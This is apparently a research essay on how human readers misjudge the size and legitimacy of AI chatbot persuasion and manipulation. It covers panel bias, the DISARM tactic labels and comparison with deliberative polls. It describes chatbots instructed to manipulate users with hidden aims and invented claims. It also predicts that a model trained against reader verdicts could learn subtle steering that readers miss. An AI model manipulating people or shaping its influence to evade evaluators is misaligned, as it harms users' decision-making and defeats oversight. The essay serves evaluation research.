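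How much the bias matters depends on how manipulation is defined. Some definitions include the outcome. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) quotes a draft of the European Union's AI Act that covers harmful decisions a person "would not have otherwise taken". To apply this test, a reader has to guess what the participant would have decided without the chatbot. A reader who overestimates how much other people are influenced will therefore find more manipulation.

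El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation mainly by method, as Akbulut and colleagues do, but also require the AI's output to be likely to convince people and to damage the way they make decisions. A reader can apply this definition without knowing whether anyone changed their mind. But judging what is "likely" still requires a prediction about other people, and a reader who thinks most people are easily led will make more pessimistic predictions.

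A stricter definition could cover only the method, such as whether the chatbot lied or invented a deadline. The bias could then affect the verdict only if the reader's estimate of influence changed how they judged the method. This could easily happen when a conversation mixes good and bad methods, as El-Sayed and colleagues think many do. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. A reader who thinks the client changed a great deal might attribute the change to the shaming.

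There is good evidence that people's opinion of a method depends on things other than the method. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, studied attitudes to "nudges", which steer people's behaviour without restricting their choices or changing what those choices cost. In the first experiment, 462 American adults read about five nudges, such as telling people what others do in the same situation. The researchers randomly paired each nudge with a liberal use, such as signing poor people up for food assistance, or a conservative one, such as getting rich people to claim tax breaks.

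Participants then had to put the example aside and rate the technique in general, including how coercive and manipulative it was. They still rated the same technique worse when the example served a policy that clashed with their politics. The difference was about 0.62 standard deviations for very liberal participants and 0.26 for very conservative ones. A difference also appeared among 107 senior state and local officials. A study of 48 mayors found a difference in the same direction, though it could be due to chance.

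These experiments varied a technique's aim but not how well people thought it worked. They show that disliking a goal can affect how people judge the method, but nobody seems to have tested whether overestimating the method's influence does too.

### What a panel of readers can fix

Evaluators often use several readers and combine their answers, which reduces random errors but not a bias that all the readers share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conversation actually moved participants by 8 points and that readers flag any conversation they estimate at more than 10. Each reader's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 6 points, and all readers share a bias of +4 points.

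One reader would wrongly flag the conversation 37% of the time without the bias and 63% of the time with it. Averaging nine readers' scores reduces the standard deviation of the random error from 6 to 2, because averaging divides it by the square root of the number of readers. But the average is still 4 points too high, so the panel flags the conversation 84% of the time, compared with 16% for nine unbiased readers.

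The table adds a conversation that moved nobody and one that moved people by 20 points.

| True shift | One reader, no bias | One reader, bias of +4 | Average of nine, no bias | Average of nine, bias of +4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 5% | 16% | Under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 8 points | 37% | 63% | 16% | 84% |
| 20 points | 95% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Averaging helps when the true shift is far from the threshold, even if the readers are biased. It hurts when the bias is large enough to push the typical estimate across the threshold, because it cancels the random error that would have put some readers' estimates back on the right side. A majority vote has the same problem, and nine biased readers would flag the 8-point conversation 79% of the time instead of 21%.

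A negative bias has the opposite effect. If a friendly chatbot moved people by slightly more than the threshold allows, and all readers underestimated its influence, a single reader would probably miss the case. A panel would be even more likely to miss it, and the panel's agreement would make the mistake look well supported.

Readers can also make the same mistake about a transcript. If a participant typed "you've convinced me" only to be polite, nine readers may all believe it. Agreement among readers is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

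Averaging forecasts can work well when the forecasters have little bias in common. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 experts predicted how hard people would work at a task under 15 incentives. The average prediction was quite accurate and beat 96% of individual predictions. We don't know whether averaging would work as well for readers of AI conversations, because nobody has compared their average estimate with measured influence.

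### When readers dislike the conclusion

Readers could judge equal amounts of influence differently depending on how desirable they find it. Suppose one chatbot moves people 8 points towards a conspiracy theory and another moves them 8 points away from it. Readers who find the theory absurd might add 4 points to their estimate for the first chatbot and nothing for the second. A panel of nine would then flag the first chatbot 84% of the time and the second 16% of the time. Equal shifts are realistic, since the two effects were about the same size in Costello and colleagues' first experiment.

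Different verdicts can be justified. The chatbot in that experiment made more false claims when it promoted a conspiracy, so a reader who checked them could fairly judge it more harshly. That reader would object to the false claims just as much if the participant's beliefs hadn't changed. But a reader who infers trickery because "nobody would believe that otherwise" is judging the conclusion the chatbot argued for.

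The same bias could protect false beliefs. If most readers on a panel believed that a safe vaccine was dangerous, they might see manipulation in a conversation that accurately corrected someone who shared their view.

### Training a model on verdicts

Verdicts have wider effects when companies use them to train models. El-Sayed and colleagues list ways to reduce manipulation, including training AI classifiers to detect it and using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later behaviour. Either method could pass on the raters' mistakes.

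A model trained to avoid negative verdicts will learn to avoid whatever readers notice. If readers overrate false urgency and overlook gradual, friendly steering, training could replace the first with the second. The share of flagged conversations would fall, but the model might influence people as much as before. This is a prediction from the biases described earlier, worth testing by measuring the model's effect on participants before and after such training.

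Companies might also use verdicts to decide whether a model is safe to release. A negative bias is more dangerous in this case, because a company could release a model that strongly influences people in ways readers miss. Comparing two models is safer than judging one against a fixed threshold, since a bias that applies equally to both cancels out, but it won't cancel out if one model is blunt and the other charming.

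Google DeepMind avoided part of this problem for Gemini 3 by measuring changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour. The manipulation results published with the model came from methods described by Akbulut and colleagues. They still relied on readers to judge the model's persuasive tactics, because they checked their AI judge against 5,401 annotations from crowd workers and others from experts and their own team. If those annotators shared a bias about what counts as an appeal to fear, the AI judge could appear accurate while making the same mistake.

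### Relying on participants' approval

An evaluator could instead accept any change of mind that the participant endorses. This would respect participants' judgment, but it could easily miss manipulation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, most participants in both the financial and emotional scenarios found the manipulative agents helpful, and fewer than one in ten in the emotional scenarios mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

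Participants' explanations are not much more reliable as a test of legitimacy. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people whose belief in a conspiracy theory fell after talking to an AI mostly credited its facts, evidence and logic, but a person misled by invented evidence would probably also credit the evidence. Participants' comments do give some indication of how far they moved. About 22% of those whose belief fell by 20 points or less criticised the AI, compared with 6% of those whose belief fell further.

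A participant's opinion of a chatbot also doesn't show how influential it was. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six AI models. Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of the qualities they judged, and thought DeepSeek V3.1 was accurate, compelling and enjoyable. Yet the researchers found no reliable difference in how the models changed people's views.

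It would be better to ask participants for approval after telling them what the chatbot did. When Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims, belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points on average and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. Few participants can have fully endorsed a belief they gave up so quickly. But the correction was another persuasive AI conversation, so the drop doesn't show what they would have concluded after checking the facts alone.

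### The missing experiment

The most useful experiment would compare readers' estimates with measured influence, and the same readers' self-estimates with what happens to people like them. It would need four groups:

| Group | Task | Measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | Discuss an issue with a chatbot | Belief before and after |
| Control group | Talk to the chatbot about something unrelated | Belief before and after |
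| Readers | Read one participant's transcript | Estimated shift for the participant and for themselves |
| Readers' counterparts | Discuss the issue with the same chatbot | Belief before and after |

The researchers would randomly assign participants to talk about the issue or join the control group. They would also recruit readers and their counterparts from one pool and divide them at random. The counterparts would have the conversation themselves, and their average shift, compared with that of a control group from the same pool, would show how far such a conversation would have moved the readers. If the readers were professional evaluators, the comparison would show whether they are right to think themselves harder to persuade than the public. If readers and participants came from the same pool, the original participants could serve as the counterparts.

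A chatbot responds to what each person types, so the counterparts would have their own conversations. Readers should estimate how far a conversation with this chatbot would have moved them, rather than imagine themselves typing the participant's words.

The researchers should also tell readers what the chatbot's influence is measured against. In Akbulut and colleagues' health experiments, a chatbot with no instructions to manipulate was less likely to strengthen people's beliefs than a set of one-sided information cards, so its measured effect was negative. A reader who saw the chatbot argue its case would be unlikely to guess this, but might be right that the chatbot had more influence than saying nothing would have.

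Some of the conversations should fail to persuade, so that readers can't score well by assuming every argument works. The conversations should also vary in how blatant the persuasion is and whether it favours a true conclusion. The test should account for country too, because Akbulut and colleagues found differences between participants in India and those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. British readers might therefore misjudge Indian participants for reasons unrelated to the third-person effect.

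Such an experiment would have to be large. Individual changes in belief had a standard deviation of 25 points among Smith and colleagues' unwarned participants. If the control group varied as much, detecting a 4-point bias with 80% probability would take roughly 600 participants and 600 controls for each kind of conversation. Different kinds of conversation could share a control group if they covered the same issue.

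The right correction would depend on the result:

| Result | What an evaluator should do |
| --- | --- |
| Readers overrate every kind of conversation by about the same amount | Subtract that amount from their estimates |
| Readers overrate blatant persuasion and underrate subtle persuasion | Correct each kind separately |
| Readers judge participants accurately but underrate themselves | Leave the estimates for participants alone |
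| Estimates don't rise and fall with measured influence | Stop using readers to judge size |

Researchers could start with the conversations that Costello and colleagues have put online. Readers would see each transcript without the participant's ratings or the later correction, and estimate how much the participant's belief changed. Researchers could then check these estimates against the average changes posted with the conversations. Because the chatbot argued for conspiracies in some conversations and against them in others, researchers could also test whether readers' estimates depend on which side it argued.

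The main weakness is the lack of a control group, though Costello and colleagues had reason to expect little drift. Hewitt and colleagues included a control group that chatted about travel, and they have published their data. A small study using old transcripts couldn't test readers' estimates for themselves, but it could show within weeks whether their estimates for others are badly wrong.

### Asking better questions

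Evaluators can improve their questions before this experiment is run. They should ask readers to separately estimate the size of the change, describe the method and judge its legitimacy. Many annotation projects ask for the verdict first. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students said whether a dialogue contained manipulation, and only those who said yes chose techniques from a list. The majority decided the final label. A student who had already said yes might look for a technique to justify the answer.

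A safer approach would start with concrete questions, such as "Did the chatbot state anything false?" and "Did it hide its aim?" The students in *SELF-PERCEPT* found manipulation through anger or shaming fairly easy to label, but struggled with denial and feigned innocence. Their overall agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.429, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Separate questions would at least show whether readers disagree about what the chatbot did or about whether it was acceptable.

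But asking separately may not be enough. Tannenbaum and colleagues told people to ignore the example, and it still affected their ratings of the technique. The political bias disappeared when the researchers left the example out. This suggests that evaluators should hide information that could bias their ratings where they can. One group of readers could judge the chatbot's methods without seeing the participant's final opinion, while a second group estimates the size of the change.

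Evaluators can't hide the topic of a conversation about immigration. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest presenting a technique with examples from both sides of politics. Evaluators could adapt this by pairing conversations, so that a reader sees the chatbot use the same appeal to fear for and against immigration before deciding whether the appeal was acceptable.

Side-by-side comparison can also change people's judgments, though. According to *Are nudges getting a fair shot*, people strongly preferred traditional policies to nudges when they judged them together, but much less strongly when they judged each separately. Information about effectiveness made people more willing to endorse nudges in a direct comparison. So evaluators should use the same format for every model, and be careful about telling readers how well a technique works before asking them to judge its legitimacy.

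Evaluators also have to decide how to handle readers who use the scale differently. For *CogManip* (2026), people scored 1,680 dialogues for manipulation, and some gave scores from 0 to 120 while others used a much narrower range. The researchers rescaled each person's scores to have the same average and spread. After the same rescaling, an AI judge's scores correlated at 0.459 with the human ones. *CogManip* presents this as strong support for the judge's reliability, but the human scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the AI's.

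Rescaling each reader's scores to average zero would remove a constant bias of +4, but it would also remove the information needed for an absolute verdict. If a model manipulated everyone, its conversations would still average zero. Rescaled scores are useful for ranking conversations, but an evaluator can't use them alone to decide that a model is safe.

### Giving readers reference values and feedback

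Readers may have little idea what a large effect looks like, so evaluators could show them some typical results first. For example, Velez and colleagues' results for covert and open persuasion range from almost no influence to substantial influence.

The available evidence suggests that examples might not change estimates much. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) collected predictions about three field experiments. Before predicting, forecasters saw an example that used either a small effect or a large one (0.1 or 0.3 standard deviations, according to the study's registration). The size of the example effect made little difference to their predictions.

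This eases the worry that readers will simply copy the example, but it also gives less hope that an example will correct a bias. Real results from similar conversations might have more effect than a number in an example, though, because readers would have a reason to rely on them.

Forecasters gave higher predictions when the response slider allowed a wider range of answers. An evaluator who asks readers for a number from 0 to 100 might therefore get higher estimates than one who offers 0 to 30. The scale should also include negative numbers, since some people move away from the chatbot's position. The best check would be to give two randomly chosen groups different ranges and compare their estimates.

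Feedback would be more direct. Readers could estimate the change in some practice conversations, see the actual change, and adjust if their estimates were regularly 4 points too high. None of the studies discussed here tested this with transcripts, but experience without feedback seems unlikely to be enough. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, neither academic rank nor experience with similar settings made experts' predictions more accurate.

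Feedback on single conversations could mislead readers, because each participant's change is so noisy. If these changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, a reader would need about 150 practice conversations to reduce the uncertainty in their average error to 2 points, which is low enough for a 4-point bias to stand out. Evaluators would do better to pool the results of many readers and report separate averages for different kinds of chatbots, such as flattering and blunt ones.

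### Taking part or taking another perspective

Readers could also talk to the chatbot before they judge anyone else's conversation with it. They might notice pressure that a transcript doesn't convey, as the people Sommers and Bohns actually asked for their phones did. But if the chatbot changes their opinion without their noticing, they could conclude that it has no effect and underestimate its influence on others.

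Showing readers their own ratings from before and after the conversation would reduce that risk. An evaluator could test the remedy by having a random half of the readers take part in a conversation first, then comparing both halves' estimates with measured influence. The chatbot might win readers over and lead them to judge its arguments more kindly, so evaluators could use a different topic for the readers' own conversation.

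Perspective-taking takes less effort, and researchers have tested it on the self–other gap. In *Reducing the Bias*, Müller and Scherr had 431 people in Germany read an interview about using a sunbed before sunbathing. In one version, a tanning lobbyist claimed that using a sunbed first prevents skin cancer. The researchers instructed some participants to read the interview from other readers' perspective. The table shows how much influence people thought the lobbyist's arguments had, on a scale from 1 to 7.

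| | On themselves | On the general population | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction | 1.65 | 4.09 | 2.44 |
| Took others' perspective | 2.34 | 3.94 | 1.60 |

The gap shrank by about a third, but almost entirely because people gave higher estimates of the influence on themselves. The small fall in their estimates for others could be due to chance. This would barely help an evaluator who needs to know how far the chatbot moved the participant, because the biased panel of nine would still flag the 8-point conversation about 84% of the time.

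Müller and Scherr couldn't tell whether the new self-ratings were more accurate because they didn't measure how much the interview changed people's minds. Taking the perspective of one participant, whose words the reader can see, might also work differently from imagining the general population. Still, the result shows why an evaluator shouldn't judge a remedy by whether it narrows the gap.

### Warning participants during the conversation

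Evaluators could also try to prevent manipulation as it happens. Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that labels a chatbot's manipulative tactics while someone is using it. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice appears saying that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, small tags show whether a reply applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When the user clicks on a reply, the interface highlights the relevant phrase and displays the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label shows how often the chatbot has used such tactics.

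With the labels, people moved much less towards the chatbot's hidden aim, and random assignment makes this good evidence that the labels caused the difference. But every participant talked to a chatbot with a harmful aim, so the experiment can't show whether the labels helped people recognise bad advice or just made them suspicious of any advice. A better test would add an honest chatbot whose advice sometimes carried a mistaken warning. Labels supplied by biased readers could turn people against good advice.

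The labels were also based on unusually good information. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and aim to use, if any, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. Smith and colleagues had first tried to label conversations from the text alone. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.352 to 0.486). An AI classifier barely agreed with them (0.010 to 0.106).

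An evaluator who tests a chatbot with known instructions could keep a similar record and use it to check readers' judgments of the chatbot's method. The record would show what the chatbot was instructed to do, but not whether it succeeded. Ordinary chatbots come with no such record, so the evaluator would have to judge the text.

The experiment also offers some evidence on how much a participant's replies reveal. Smith and colleagues sorted 1,927 messages from people who saw warnings. About 40% went along with the chatbot without resistance, such as "Ok thank you, that could be helpful". Another 28% disputed its claims, and fewer than 5% confronted it about its motives.

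People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim, but the correlation was only .28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. Confronting the chatbot about its motives had no reliable link with which way people moved, so someone who wrote "are you trying to manipulate me" might still have been persuaded. A participant's objections are therefore some evidence of whether the chatbot persuaded them, but they don't settle it. These participants had seen warnings, and the pattern could differ for people who hadn't.

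If evaluators added DISARM's labels to transcripts, readers could spot subtle tactics more easily, but they might also overrate the chatbot's influence. Readers should know whether the participant saw the labels too, since that greatly affects how much the chatbot is likely to have persuaded the participant.

### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Researchers can judge influence without asking readers how large it was. Hewitt and colleagues compared the effects of AI conversations with those of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens give their opinions before and after studying balanced material, discussing it in small groups and questioning competing experts. Hewitt and colleagues argue that this is a legitimate way to change people's minds, so influence that moves opinion in similar directions is less worrying than influence that doesn't.

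The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls conducted between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models. The researchers assigned three quarters of them to discuss a policy topic and the rest to discuss travel. They had not told the models to persuade anyone.

Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. The link was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = .02) and the questions about AI (p = .01). It did not appear among people who had talked with the AI about travel, so just using a chatbot or answering the questions twice is unlikely to explain it.

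This method largely avoids the third-person effect, because it compares measured changes in opinion and doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a stranger. It also doesn't treat a large change as bad in itself. If informed citizens changed their opinion of a proposal a lot after careful discussion, a chatbot that shifted people's opinions in the same direction might have given them good information.

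But very different methods can produce the same average change. A chatbot could invent statistics in favour of a carbon tax and push opinion in the same direction as a careful discussion would. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar results don't imply similar mechanisms, and they say developers shouldn't train models to match the polls. A model trained that way could learn to produce the approved shift by any method that worked.

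The polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, while the AI conversations left the distance between them almost unchanged. The spread of opinion increased slightly after the AI conversations, though not reliably more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this. An evaluator who looked only at the average shift would miss this difference between the polls and the AI conversations.

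Deliberative polls don't help with individual conversations or with topics that no poll has covered, such as whether a particular person should put their savings into a risky fund. They can also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. A chatbot might also sometimes have better information than the people who prepared a poll, so a result that differed from the poll's would count in its favour.

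The study's biggest gap is that it included no manipulative chatbot. To test whether the comparison can detect manipulation, researchers could instruct some models to mislead people about the same proposals and see whether the resemblance to the polls disappears. Some of these models should mislead people in the direction the polls moved, where the method seems most likely to fail.
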